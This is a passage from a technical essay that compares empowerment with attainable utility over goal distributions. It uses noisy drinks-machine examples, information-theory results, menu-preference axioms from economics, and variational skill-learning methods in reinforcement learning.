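| Empowerment (bits) | 0.500 | 0.471 |
| Z | 1.5 | 1.76 |
| Attainable utility, Z/3 | 0.500 | 0.587 |
| log₂ Z | 0.585 | 0.816 |
| Power, ζ = 2 | −0.415 | 0.631 |
| Empowerment minus noise penalty, ζ = 2 | −0.500 | −0.059 |

Machine A has higher empowerment than machine B but lower attainable utility. No increasing function converts one measure into the other, so the ranking claim is false for uniform single-outcome goals. Raising ζ to 2 widens machine B's lead in power. The machines are examples of two standard noisy channels, the erasure channel and the symmetric channel, and Issa and colleagues give the leakage of both for any error rate.

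Removing the odd goal of wanting the machine to fail makes the disagreement worse. If D includes only tea and coffee, the agent succeeds half the time with machine A and 88% of the time with machine B. Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of these two machines only if the agent wants "failed" more than 43% of the time. Other kinds of fixed goals need a separate argument.

Comparing the dial with machine A shows the same thing. Both have three outcomes and a Z of 1.5, so their attainable utility is equal in worlds of three outcomes each, but the dial's empowerment is 0.585 bits and machine A's is 0.5 bits.

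The machines differ in whether an observer can recognize a mistake. With machine A, an observer who sees tea knows that the agent pressed the tea button, and one who sees "failed" knows that the outcome doesn't reveal which button was pressed. With machine B, the agent probably pressed the tea button if tea comes out, but the tea could be an error. This difference doesn't help an agent that wants one cup of tea and has one press, but it becomes valuable over many presses.

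### What empowerment counts when the agent can try again

Suppose the drinks go onto a conveyor belt in the order they arrive, with a gap for each failure, and the agent can't remove any of them. The agent wants the belt to hold more tea than coffee, or more coffee than tea, after a certain number of presses, and it presses the same button every time. After one press, machine B succeeds 88% of the time and machine A 50%. After three presses, the figures are 96.0% and 87.5%. After nine presses, machine A is slightly better. It fails only if all nine presses fail, which happens 0.195% of the time (1 in 512), while machine B fails 0.206% of the time. After 21 presses, machine A fails about once in two million attempts and machine B about once in 120,000.

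This example has only two goals, however long the agent keeps pressing, but empowerment depends on how many goals the agent can choose between. With machine A, the agent can work through a list of drinks, pressing the button for each one until it arrives. A thousand presses produce at least 450 drinks with about 99.9% probability, so the agent can almost certainly put any of the 2⁴⁵⁰ possible lists of 450 drinks on the belt in the right order. With more presses, the number of drinks per press that the agent can count on gets closer to 0.5. The number of lists therefore grows roughly like 2^(0.5k) for k presses, and the exponent per press, 0.5, is machine A's empowerment.

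Machine B can't reliably produce even a short list exactly. The chance of getting twenty drinks right in a row is 0.88²⁰, or about 8%. To be reliable, its goals have to tolerate errors. Each goal must be a set of belts, large enough to include nearly everything that might happen when the agent presses a particular sequence of buttons. About 12% of k presses go wrong, and the agent can't predict which, so each sequence of presses has about 2^(0.529k) likely results. There are 2^k possible belts in all. If the sets for different goals are not to overlap, there is room for about

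2^k / 2^(0.529k) = 2^(0.471k)

of them. The exponent per press is machine B's empowerment.

Surprisingly, nearly this many sets can fit. This follows from the coding theorem that Shannon proved in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). A sender has a list of messages and a code, which assigns a sequence of inputs to each message, and a receiver tries to work out the message from the noisy outputs. In course notes from EPFL (2012), a Swiss university, the receiver's rule assigns every output sequence to exactly one message, which splits the output sequences into disjoint sets, one per message. Lecture slides from NYCU, a university in Taiwan, define capacity as the highest rate at which the sender can transmit while the probability of error shrinks to zero as the sequences get longer. Shannon's theorem shows that this rate equals the largest mutual information between a single input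 and its output.

We can turn this into a statement about goals by replacing each message with the goal of producing an outcome sequence in that message's set. An agent that uses the right code attains its goal whenever the receiver would have decoded the message correctly. So over k independent repetitions, the largest number of mutually exclusive goals that the agent can attain, each with near certainty, grows like 2^(k × E(s)). Empowerment is the number of reliably attainable goals, measured in bits per repetition. Unlike in the example with the list of drinks, the agent doesn't have to watch what happens along the way. A suitable code achieves the same rate even if the agent must commit to all its presses in advance, as the original definition of empowerment requires.

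Repetition alone doesn't explain the difference between the two measures. If D picks one exact sequence of k outcomes uniformly at random, the sum of the best chances is Z^k. For ten presses this is about 58 for machine A and 285 for machine B, so machine B still leads, by a wider margin. Most of the sum comes from small chances. Machine A produces any particular ten-drink sequence without gaps only about once in a thousand attempts, but there are 1,024 such sequences, and together they contribute 1 to the sum.

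Capacity differs from log₂ Z because it requires reliability. Issa and colleagues prove this by changing their definition of leakage to count only secrets the eavesdropper can guess with near certainty. Leakage per repetition then approaches capacity as the number of repetitions grows, whereas under the original definition it is log₂ Z for any number of repetitions. For goals, log₂ Z gives partial credit for each goal the agent might attain, while empowerment counts only goals the agent can make nearly certain by spreading its effort over many attempts.

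This interprets empowerment in terms of goals, but it doesn't supply the fixed distribution D that the ranking claim needs, because the sets of outcome sequences come from a code designed for one channel. Machine A's goals can be exact lists of drinks with gaps anywhere, while machine B's are collections of approximately correct lists. An agent that wanted one of machine B's sets would have to care about a very specific pattern of near misses.

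### Why a single attempt is different

If a goal counts only when a single press is almost certain to achieve it, neither machine offers two separate goals. On machine A, the tea button guarantees only "tea or failed" and the coffee button guarantees only "coffee or failed". These overlap, so they don't count as two separate goals. On machine B, each button guarantees only "tea or coffee". The number of mutually exclusive goals is therefore one for each machine, and its logarithm is 0 bits, although both machines have positive empowerment. If a success rate of 85% is enough, machine B offers two goals and machine A still offers one. A single-press count therefore either ties the machines or ranks machine B first.

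The repetitions must also be independent, with the agent starting each one in the same state. Suppose machine A breaks down permanently the first time it fails. The first press has the same probabilities as before, so one-press empowerment is still 0.5 bits. But the agent now gets only one drink on average before the breakdown, however many times it plans to press, so the number of lists it can reliably produce no longer grows with k.

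Measuring empowerment over more steps doesn't remove the need for repeated uses of the channel. N-step empowerment treats the whole plan as a single input to a larger channel, which the agent uses once. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make the same distinction for their version of empowerment, which covers a whole interaction. They say it can be interpreted as a count of goals only in the limit of repeated uses, except in deterministic environments. There, one use is enough, because every reachable outcome is a goal the agent can attain with certainty. In a noisy world, an agent would have to carry out its n-step plan, return to where it started, and repeat this many times before its empowerment described how many goals it could reliably attain.

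## Can any fixed distribution of goals reproduce empowerment?

Under uniform single-outcome goals, the two drinks machines rank in the opposite order to their empowerment, but other goals can give the same order. For example, if the agent wants the machine to fail half the time, machine A, which has more empowerment, leads by 0.50 to 0.44. However, when results are uncertain, no fixed distribution of goals can match empowerment's ranking in general. The proof compares the two machines before and after they develop the same fault.

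### The same fault in both machines

Suppose that half the time, the machine ignores which button the agent pressed and delivers tea or coffee with equal probability. The agent can't tell in advance when this will happen.

Take any goal and any button. The expected utility is now half what it was before, plus half the expected utility of a random drink. The second part is the same for both buttons, so it doesn't affect which button is best. The best expected utility is therefore also half the old one plus half that of a random drink. This holds for each goal, so it holds for the average over goals:

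AU_D(faulty machine) = ½ AU_D(original machine) + ½ R

Here R is the average utility of a random drink under D, which is the same for both machines. Subtracting one machine from the other gives

AU_D(faulty A) − AU_D(faulty B) = ½ [AU_D(A) − AU_D(B)]

Whatever D is, the fault halves the gap between the machines and can't change which one is ahead.

Empowerment behaves differently. Faulty machine A lights up "failed" a quarter of the time, equally often for both buttons, so this outcome is no help in inferring which button was pressed. Otherwise it delivers a drink, which is the right one two-thirds of the time. Its empowerment is 0.75 × [1 − h(1/3)] = 0.061 bits, where h(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. Faulty machine B delivers the wrong drink 31% of the time, so its empowerment is 1 − h(0.31) = 0.107 bits.

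| | A | B | Faulty A | Faulty B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drink | 50% | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| Wrong drink | 0% | 12% | 25% | 31% |
| "Failed" | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Empowerment (bits) | 0.500 | 0.471 | 0.061 | 0.107 |
| AU, "failed" wanted half the time | 0.500 | 0.440 | 0.375 | 0.345 |

Suppose E(s) = f(AU_D(s)) for some D and some strictly increasing f. Machine A has more empowerment than machine B, so it must have more attainable utility. Faulty A must then have more attainable utility than faulty B, and therefore more empowerment. But faulty A has less empowerment than faulty B, so the ranking claim is false for every fixed D, and the number claim is false too.

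The fault hurts machine A more because a drink from machine A used to identify the button with certainty, and now the drink may be random. Ji and colleagues restate the general rule that mutual information is convex in the channel. For fixed action probabilities, a blend of two channels carries at most the weighted average of the information each carries alone. Half of each machine's blend carries nothing, so at most 0.25 bits can remain for A and 0.235 for B. Those amounts would remain if the fault always lit up "failed", because the observer would then never mistake a random drink for a chosen one. An agent that wants tea doesn't have this problem, because a random tea satisfies it as well as one it chose.

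A second proof needs only one kind of lamp. Give two copies of the working switch different faults. Half the time, the first leaves its lamp off whatever the agent does, and the second turns its lamp on or off at random. By the same arithmetic, each faulty switch has an attainable utility halfway between that of the working switch and that of a lamp the agent can't control, which is always off in the first case and random in the second. Both uncontrollable lamps have zero empowerment, so a distribution that matched empowerment's ranking, ties included, would have to give them equal attainable utility. The two faulty switches would then have equal attainable utility too, but the first has an empowerment of 0.322 bits and the second 0.189. Gumbel goals, which exactly reproduce empowerment when results are certain, give both faulty switches 0.5 bits when their attainable utility is converted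 to the same scale.

The proofs show that no fixed distribution of goals matches empowerment for every channel, or even for every channel with two outcomes. A distribution can still match empowerment in a world that contains only a few of these states, as the goal of making the machine fail does for machines A and B alone.

### Rankings that come from uncertain tastes

Economists have studied a very similar question about menus. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) describes someone who must choose a menu now and order dinner from it several months later. If she knew what she would feel like eating, a menu would be worth only as much as its best dish. If she prefers a menu with both fish and steak to a menu with either one alone, she must be unsure of her future taste.

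Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, worked out which rankings of menus can arise in this way. The value of a menu is

V(menu) = Σ over tastes of [ max over dishes of U(dish, taste) ]

Dividing this by the number of tastes gives attainable utility for equally likely goals. The menu is the set of outcomes the agent can reach with certainty. Kreps's conditions are weak. The ranking must compare any two menus and contain no cycles, and a menu must be at least as good as any menu it contains. Finally, if some extra dishes add nothing to a menu, they must still add nothing after the menu has gained other dishes.

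Ranking menus by log₂ n, where n is the number of dishes, meets all three conditions. It meets the last because a dish adds nothing only if it was already on the menu. So Kreps's theorem shows, without using Gumbel distributions, that some goals give the same ranking of states as empowerment when results are certain. But the theorem shows this for every ranking in which each new outcome raises the score, however arbitrary the ranking is otherwise, so the existence of suitable goals is weak evidence that empowerment is about goals.

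These goals are also far from unique. Dekel and colleagues give an example with three options in which two completely different sets of tastes both rank menus by length. One can build such an example with tea, coffee and water. The first set contains the three single-outcome goals. The second contains three equally likely orderings, in which the best drink is worth 2, the next 1 and the last 0:

- tea, then water, then coffee
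- water, then coffee, then tea
- coffee, then tea, then water

Menus of one, two and three drinks score 1/3, 2/3 and 1 with the first set, and 1, 5/3 and 2 with the second. Both sets rank the menus in the same order, so we can't tell from the ranking alone whether the agent has one favourite drink and is indifferent between the others, or is never indifferent.

### Menus that contain lotteries

Dekel and colleagues solved this problem by allowing lotteries on the menu. An item can then be, for example, a coin toss between coffee and water. A state where actions have uncertain results is a menu of this kind, because each action a is a lottery that gives outcome x with probability p(x|a).

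When menus include lotteries, adding an option can raise the score under one set of tastes but not the other. For example, a menu might offer tea for certain or a coin toss between coffee and water. With single-outcome goals, adding a coin toss between tea and coffee leaves the score at 2/3. With the three orderings, it raises the score from 1.5 to 1.67, because an agent that likes coffee best and water least prefers the new toss to both existing options.

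One can also mix whole menus. In a half-and-half mix of two menus, each item combines one item from the first menu with one from the second, and a coin toss decides which of the two the agent gets. The faulty drinks machines are mixes of this kind, where the second menu has only one item, the random drink. The *independence* axiom requires that if one menu is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed with the same third menu in the same proportions.

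The main theorem concerns rankings that compare all menus consistently, change continuously with the probabilities, and aren't indifferent between everything. Such a ranking orders menus by a positively weighted sum, across tastes, of the best expected utility each menu offers if and only if it satisfies independence and never ranks a menu below part of itself. In a correction published under the same title, Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) added a continuity condition that the original theorem needed for rankings that may favour smaller menus. They showed that the version stated here doesn't need it.

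Empowerment satisfies every condition of this theorem except independence. It is a single number that varies continuously with the probabilities, and additional actions never lower it. The drinks machines violate independence, because A is better than B until one mixes both with a random drink.

Dekel and colleagues defend independence in two steps, which help locate the disagreement. In the first, a coin toss decides which menu the agent gets, and the agent sees the result before choosing. If two such tosses give the same menu on tails, only their heads menus differ, so the toss with the better heads menu should be better. Average empowerment passes this test. Suppose an agent finds either a working machine or a dispenser of random drinks, with equal chance, and can see which it has found. Its average empowerment is 0.25 bits if the working machine is A and 0.235 bits if it is B.

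In the second step, the agent has to choose before it learns how the coin landed. An agent whose later preferences obey the ordinary rules of expected utility shouldn't mind this, because if it prefers the first of two lotteries, it still prefers that one when there is some chance of getting neither. For example, an agent that wants tea should press the tea button in both cases. Empowerment fails at this step, dropping to 0.061 and 0.107 bits.

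A weaker theorem in the same paper does cover empowerment. It assumes only that the ranking of menus is consistent and continuous, that some menus are better than others, and that letting the agent randomise between the items on a menu doesn't change the menu's value. A menu's value is then some function of the best expected utility the agent can get from it under each taste. So one could in principle calculate empowerment from a complete list of how well the agent could do at each possible goal. But the calculation can't be an average, or an increasing function of an average. Dekel and colleagues mention one example of a different rule, which scores a menu by the worst utility on the list.

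When a ranking does satisfy independence, Dekel and colleagues prove that essentially only one set of expected-utility tastes fits it. However, the ranking doesn't determine how likely each taste is. A goal worth 2 that D picks a quarter of the time contributes as much to attainable utility as a goal worth 1 that D picks half the time. Ahn and Sarver show that one can separate probabilities from stakes by also observing what the agent later chooses from its menu.

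### If working out what one wants is costly

One could object that independence is too strict, because real agents have to think before they choose. *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation* (Ergin and Sarver, 2010) models a person who is unsure of her tastes and can learn about them through effortful thought. She would rather know which menu she is getting before she starts to think.

Suppose a long wine list is worth 8 to a diner who studies it and 5 to one who picks blindly, and the effort of studying subtracts 1. A short list is worth 6.5 without any study. The diner prefers the long list, by 7 to 6.5. Now suppose that half the time the waiter ignores the order and brings the house wine. This halves the average benefit of choosing from either list, but studying still subtracts 1, so the long list contributes 4 − 1 = 3 and the short list 3.25. The diner now rationally prefers the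 short list.

For this reason, models of hidden thinking replace independence with a weaker axiom, which *Information-Dependent Utilities and Beliefs* (2021) calls aversion to randomization. Under this axiom, a person who is indifferent between two menus must not prefer a half-and-half mix to either of them. Empowerment satisfies the axiom because a mix of two menus never has more than their average empowerment. So empowerment might seem to be attainable utility after all, for an agent that needs effort to find out its goal.

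The drinks machines rule this out too. The cost of thinking can explain why a fault changes the ranking, but not why the ranking depends on which drink arrives when the fault occurs. The agent can't control that drink, and although it can learn by thinking whether it will like the drink, thinking can't change how much it expects to like it on average. Replacing the random drink with a "failed" light would therefore change the values of both faulty machines by the same amount and leave their order unchanged. A 2005 draft by Ergin and Sarver includes a condition of this type, translation invariance, among the axioms that characterise costly contemplation.

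Empowerment violates this condition. Machine A has more empowerment than the other machine (0.25 bits versus 0.235) if the fault lights up "failed", but less (0.061 versus 0.107) if the fault delivers a random drink. So no fixed distribution of goals reproduces empowerment's ranking, even with an added penalty for thinking, provided that the penalty depends only on what the agent learns about its goal. The effort of planning would also be an odd explanation for the reversal, since each machine has only two buttons.

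A measure can be explicitly about goals and still violate independence. Heitzig and Potham consider strict axioms about mixing hard to defend for people who aren't fully rational. They use expected values to calculate a person's capability for each goal, but only because this is the simplest formula that meets their other requirements. The exponent ζ in their measure of power then breaks independence. With ζ = 2 and single-outcome goals, a machine that always delivers tea and one that always delivers coffee both give a person 0 bits of power. If both machines are changed to deliver tea half the time regardless, the first still gives 0 bits, but the second now delivers tea or coffee with equal probability and gives −1 bit. Attainable utility would still rate the two machines equally if it did so before the change, so this measure of power isn't attainable utility for any fixed D either.

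### When every goal agrees

The two measures agree when one state's reachable set contains another's. From the first state, the agent can choose any lottery available from the second, and perhaps others. It can therefore do at least as well on every goal, so attainable utility is at least as high for every D. Empowerment is at least as high too.

For example, an agent with a perfect drinks machine can imitate machine B by pressing the wrong button 12% of the time. So the perfect machine is at least as good as B by both measures, whatever the goals. But the agent can't imitate machine A, because the perfect machine never fails. The perfect machine has twice A's empowerment, yet an agent that wants to see the "failed" sign is better off with A.

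Nasser (2017), in *On the Input-Degradedness and Input-Equivalence Between Channels*, studies this relation in communication theory. One channel can imitate another by randomising its inputs exactly when its reachable set contains the other's. Nasser also relates imitation to games in which a sender draws a message at random and picks an input, and a receiver with a fixed rule guesses the message from the output. The paper proves that one channel can imitate another exactly when it does at least as well in every such game. If we treat each message as a goal, and the chance that the receiver guesses it from a given output as the utility of that output, the sender's best success rate is attainable utility.

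So if neither reachable set contains the other, some goals favour one state and others favour the other. Dekel and colleagues rely on the same fact about menus. With three outcomes, each lottery can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and a reachable set is a region without dents or holes. If a lottery lies outside the region, a straight line can separate it from the region. Some goal gives every lottery on that line the same expected utility and ranks the outside lottery above every lottery in the region. With more outcomes, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line.

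Empowerment also respects a broader relation, introduced by Shannon, that lets one relabel or scramble the outcomes as well as randomise the actions. *Analytical and Numerical Characterizations of Shannon Ordering for Discrete Memoryless Channels* (2013) notes that a channel that can imitate another in this wider sense has at least as much capacity, although many pairs of channels can't imitate each other in either direction. The ability to achieve a goal doesn't respect this relation. If one relabels both tea and coffee as cocoa, the perfect machine becomes one that always delivers cocoa. Empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0, but an agent that wants cocoa now always gets it.

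Even when one reachable set contains another, the two measures may agree only weakly, because one can rise while the other stays the same. Suppose the three-position dial, which has an empowerment of 0.585 bits, gets a fourth position that shows 1 with a probability of 60%, and 2 and 3 with 20% each. The agent's best chance of getting a 1 rises from 50% to 60%, so attainable utility for uniform single-outcome goals rises from 0.500 to 0.533. But empowerment doesn't change. The mutual information is never more than the average divergence of the positions from a forecast that gives each number a probability of one third. The old positions each diverge from this forecast by 0.585 bits and the new one by only 0.214, so using the new position can't raise the average above 0.585.

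## Does equality return if each state may have its own goals?

Equality returns exactly if each state may have its own goals. One can build these goals from the state's own channel, so that each goal calls for a particular action. Flat goals, which value every outcome equally, could also match empowerment trivially, but they ignore what the agent can do.

### Goals built from the channel

Let z label the actions, or whole policies, available in state s. Let p*(z) be the distribution over them that achieves channel capacity, and let q*(x) be how often outcome x occurs when the agent chooses in this way. Now create one goal for each action that p* uses. Goal z gives outcome x the utility

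u_z(x) = log₂ [p(x|z) / q*(x)]

The utility is positive if action z makes the outcome more likely than it is on average, and negative if z makes it less likely. If z cannot produce the outcome, the utility is minus infinity.

Suppose the agent has goal z but takes action a. Writing p_a and p_z for the outcome distributions of the two actions, its expected utility is

Σ p_a(x) log₂ [p_z(x) / q*(x)] = D(p_a‖q*) − D(p_a‖p_z)

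The second divergence is never negative, and it is zero when a is z. The first is at most E(s) for any action, and exactly E(s) for every action that p* uses. So action z yields exactly E(s) on goal z, and no other action yields more. This maximum is the same for every goal, so attainable utility equals E(s) however often D picks each goal.

The statement about the first divergence holds because p* is the best distribution. Mutual information is the average divergence of the actions in use from the blend q*. If the agent shifts a small share of its choices to action a, mutual information changes at a rate of D(p_a‖q*) − E(s). This rate can't be positive, because mutual information is already at its maximum, so no action diverges from q* by more than E(s). The actions in use diverge by E(s) on average, so each of them diverges by exactly that much. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021),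 in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for skills, and Ji and colleagues extend the result to continuous states.

Machine B, which delivers the right drink 88% of the time, illustrates the result. Its best distribution chooses each button half the time, so tea and coffee are equally likely. For the tea goal, the reward is log₂(0.88/0.5) = 0.816 for tea and log₂(0.12/0.5) = −2.059 for coffee. Pressing the tea button gives an average reward of 0.88 × 0.816 − 0.12 × 2.059 = 0.471, which equals machine B's empowerment. Pressing the coffee button would give −1.71.

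By Bayes' rule, the ratio p(x|z)/q*(x) equals p(z|x)/p*(z), the probability of z after an observer sees the outcome divided by its probability before. An agent with goal z therefore wants to leave evidence that it chose z. On machine A, which never delivers the wrong drink, the right drink is worth 1 bit. The "failed" light is worth 0, because it provides no evidence about which button the agent pressed.

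Goals built from the channel escape the proof that no fixed distribution works, because the value of an outcome can change with the channel. With fixed goals, a cup of tea would be worth the same even after the machines start delivering random drinks half the time. Here, its value under the tea goal on machine A drops from 1 to 0.415, because tea is now weaker evidence that the agent pressed the tea button.

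### What the equality is worth

Comparing two states by empowerment is like comparing the marks of two students who took different exams, because each state is scored on its own goals. A drinks machine that never fails has an empowerment of 1 bit and scores 1 on its own goals. Machine B is faulty and delivers the right drink 69% of the time. The machine that never fails scores only 0.816 on machine B's goals, because the right drink is worth only 0.816 under them. The table scores all three machines on each machine's goals.

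| Goals built from | Perfect machine | Machine B | Faulty machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect machine | 1 | −∞ | −∞ |
| Machine B | 0.816 | 0.471 | −0.076 |
| Faulty machine B | 0.465 | 0.326 | 0.107 |

The diagonal contains each machine's empowerment. No single row contains all three values, so no one machine's goals measure the empowerment of all three machines. Under the perfect machine's goals, a wrong drink is infinitely bad.

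When results are certain, the construction shows how little the equality explains. If an agent can reach n outcomes, each goal has a reward of log₂ n for one of them and minus infinity for the others. The agent always succeeds, whether it has two options or a thousand. The state with a thousand options scores higher only because its goals have larger rewards, and the size of the reward is the state's empowerment. Gumbel goals are much more informative in this case because they give the same result without using n in their definition.

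The constructed goals also leave out most of what an agent might want. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine show that every skill that maximises mutual information is the best policy for some reward function, but that some policies that are best for a reward function are not among these skills. Barring coincidences, a world with ten states yields at most ten distinct skills. With four actions, up to 4¹⁰ policies, about a million, could each be best for some reward. In the example of the three-position dial with an added fourth position, an agent that wants to see a 1 should choose the fourth position, but the distribution that achieves capacity never uses it, so none of the constructed goals requires it.

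### Estimating the goals

To calculate these utilities, one has to know p(z|x), the probability that the agent chose z given the outcome. In a large environment this is usually impractical, so researchers replace it with an estimate q(z|x), typically from a neural network that sees the outcome and guesses z. The agent's reward is then

log q(z|x) − log p(z)

where p(z) is how often the agent draws each z. The average reward equals the mutual information between z and the outcome, minus the average KL divergence of the true p(z|x) from the estimate. It therefore never exceeds the mutual information, which in turn never exceeds empowerment. This is the *variational lower bound*. With the best p and a perfect estimate, it is exact.

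The bound explains why the diagonal entry is the largest in each column of the table. For any p and q, the rewards define a distribution of goals, and a state's attainable utility under these goals is at most its empowerment. Some p and q reach that limit, so a state's empowerment is its attainable utility under the goals of this form on which it does best.

*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* tests the bound in environments with up to 400 states. Empowerment maps estimated from small images matched those calculated exactly, with peaks in the same places.

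*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) applied the bound to policies that react to what happens during an episode. At the start of each one, the agent draws a label z and follows the corresponding policy until it stops. The network guesses z from the start and end points, and the agent receives the reward above. In one experiment, an agent moved around a grid and had a 20% chance of being pushed at random after each step. It had thirty equally likely labels, so the reward could be at most log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits. It learned to go to a different small area for each label.

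Another of their grids shows why it matters that the policies can react. In some cells only left and right are safe, in others only up and down, and a wrong move traps the agent for a long time. Moves also fail at random, so an agent that commits to a plan soon loses track of which kind of cell it is in. Empowerment calculated for fixed plans is therefore low here and falls as the plans get longer, even though an agent that observes its position can reach many places.

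In the general version of Variational Intrinsic Control, both p and q depend on the starting state, which is necessary for the bound to be exact everywhere. But *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (2018) notes that in the experiments, p was fixed and q took only the final state as input. For a given q, a label therefore stood for the same goal wherever the agent started.

*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) also fixed p. Its method, DIAYN, draws skills from a finite list with equal probability and rewards the agent in every state it visits, with a bonus for acting randomly. The researchers found that when the agent learns p, it draws the most distinctive skills more often, so only those get enough practice to improve, and soon only a handful are used. With a fixed p, simulated robots learned to run, hop and flip without any reward for doing so.

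The goals in these methods change during training. *Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure as alternating between fitting q to what the agent currently does with each skill and training the agent to earn more reward under the new q.

*Explore, Discover and Learn* (Campos, Trott and colleagues, 2020) shows that this can keep the agent in states it already knows. With N skills, a familiar state can earn a reward of up to log N, while a state that no skill has visited earns 0, because the network can only guess at random which skill led there. In a maze, most skills learned by existing methods never left the first room. Campos and colleagues avoided the problem by first choosing which states the skills should cover and then keeping the rewards fixed.

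*Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (Kwon, 2020) shows that one version of Variational Intrinsic Control, which has no explicit labels, uses a biased reward when results are uncertain and so settles on inferior policies.

### Having control and using it

An agent can learn skills without seeking empowerment. Ji and colleagues distinguish *effective* empowerment, the mutual information that a particular set of skills achieves from a state, from *potential* empowerment, the most that any set could achieve. Potential empowerment is E(s) with reactive policies as the actions. It is a property of the state, whereas effective empowerment also depends on what the agent has learned. DIAYN improves an agent's skills but doesn't teach it to go to states from which better skills are possible.

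Gregor and colleagues recognised that the average reward also estimates a state's empowerment, and that an agent could use this estimate to decide where to go. They argued that the agent should look for states where it will have the most control after learning, rather than where it already has the most.

Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, built such an agent for large environments. One of its policies learns skills, and the other goes to states where those skills earn a high average reward. That average is at most the effective empowerment, which is at most the potential empowerment, so the agent ranks states by a lower bound on both. A state can rank too low because the agent hasn't yet learned what it could do there.

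In the survival game Crafter, the agent learned to make tools and to build houses at night, when enemies appear. Ji, Lin and colleagues counted only changes to the agent's inventory as outcomes, because full control over its health would have included a skill for lowering it.

### Using the same goals everywhere

One could also choose p and q once and use them in every state. The rewards then form a fixed goal distribution D, and attainable utility under D is a lower bound on empowerment. Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that a familiar method does this. Let z be a place the agent should reach, and let q(z|x) be a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a fixed width σ around the place x where it ends up. Then, in nats,

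log q(z|x) = constant − |z − x|²/(2σ²)

The agent loses reward in proportion to its squared distance from the target. This is ordinary goal-reaching, in which the agent learns to go to any place it is given. Choi and colleagues call the bound "very loose" because q doesn't adapt to the agent. But the reward function stays fixed while the agent learns, which makes learning more stable.

They also let the agent learn the width of the Gaussian separately for each direction. In a simulation where a point mass moved in two dimensions and random forces pushed it in only one, the learned width was 0.37 in the undisturbed direction and 1.65 in the disturbed one. The goals had thus started to adapt to the channel. Misses in the undisturbed direction were penalized more heavily, so the agent concentrated on what it could control.

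A fixed set of targets can be too small or too large. Suppose a robot on a rail can stop exactly where it wants within 5 metres of its starting point, σ is 1 metre, and the targets are spread evenly over a stretch of rail centred on the robot. If the stretch is 2 metres long, the average reward is −0.33 bits. It is 2.00 bits for 10 metres and about zero for 20 metres, because many targets are then far out of reach. The best length is about 13 metres, which gives 2.25 bits. (Empowerment itself is infinite here, because the robot can stop at infinitely many different points.)

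A second robot with twice the range would also score 2.00 bits on the 10-metre stretch, because the extra reach doesn't help with any of those targets. Its own best stretch is about 23 metres long and gives 3.13 bits. So the robots score the same on the fixed targets but differently when the targets are chosen for each robot.

*Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) presents goal-conditioned empowerment, a method that learns the range of targets for each starting state and keeps the fixed Gaussian. The agent first practises reaching targets in and near the current range. The method then expands, shrinks or moves the range, with a reward for size and a penalty for including targets the agent misses. The goals again depend on the state, but only through the size and position of the range.

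The method can also use several levels, each choosing targets for the one below. With four levels, a simulated four-legged robot learned to reach targets across an 800-by-800-unit area, compared with 4 by 4 for DIAYN's published result. However, the method needs a model of how the environment works, and the range has to be a box. In a maze, reachable and unreachable places lie close together, so the box can't grow without including places the agent can't reach.

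### Can the labels at least be equally likely?

DIAYN's finite list of equally likely skills can also make the bound loose, even if the estimate q is perfect. Ji and colleagues give a two-skill example equivalent to a faulty light switch. "Down" always leaves the lamp off, and "up" turns it on half the time. If the agent uses both equally, the mutual information is 0.311 bits. The best distribution uses "up" 2/5 of the time and gives 0.322 bits.

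If the agent uses both actions equally often, the lamp is on a quarter of the time. The outcome distribution of "down" diverges from this overall distribution by 0.415 bits and that of "up" by only 0.208, so using "down" more often increases the mutual information. When the agent uses "up" 2/5 of the time, both divergences are 0.322 bits, and they must be equal when the mutual information is at its maximum.

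The loss disappears if z is a continuous number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent can press "down" whenever z is below 0.6 and "up" otherwise. Five equally likely labels would also be enough here, with three for "down" and two for "up". Ji and colleagues prove that a continuous uniform label works in general, because a suitable policy can convert it into any distribution over skills. Zheng and colleagues already use a continuous label, drawn uniformly from the surface of a sphere.

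So p(z) can be the same in every state without any loss, but q(z|x), which determines the outcomes that each label rewards, has to vary with the state. If q is also the same in every state, the goals no longer depend on the state, and the proof against fixed distributions applies again.

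## Is empowerment performance on the worst-case goal?

No average over a fixed distribution of goals reproduces empowerment, but a state could also be scored by the goal on which the agent does worst. In the simplest version, each goal is a single outcome x, and the score is the minimum over all x of m(x), the agent's best chance of reaching x. This score is zero if any outcome is out of reach. The perfect drinks machine scores 0 because it can't light up the "failed" sign, while machine A, which fails half the time, scores 1/2. Ignoring unreachable outcomes doesn't help, because an agent whose actions have deterministic results then scores 1 whether it has two options or a thousand.

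Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021) give the adversary more freedom in *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward*. In the simplest case, the adversary can choose any reward function whose squared rewards add up to at most 1. If the agent can reach each of n outcomes with certainty, the adversary does the most harm by giving each one a reward of −1/√n. A state with 4 reachable outcomes then scores −0.5, and one with 100 scores −0.1. When results are certain, this score therefore ranks states in the same order as empowerment.

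Empowerment and worst-case performance can disagree when outcomes are partly random. The worst-case score is then minus the smallest value of √Σp(x)² the agent can achieve, which depends only on how evenly it can spread probability across outcomes. A working light switch and a lamp that comes on at random half the time, whatever the agent does, both score −0.71. The agent sees the reward function before it acts, but this doesn't help if the adversary has made all the agent's options equally bad.

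Zahavy and colleagues built sets of policies by adding one policy at a time, training each on the reward function for which the current set did worst. In simulations, the resulting policies moved in very different ways, so an agent can also learn diverse skills from an objective that isn't empowerment.

### A worst case for a forecaster

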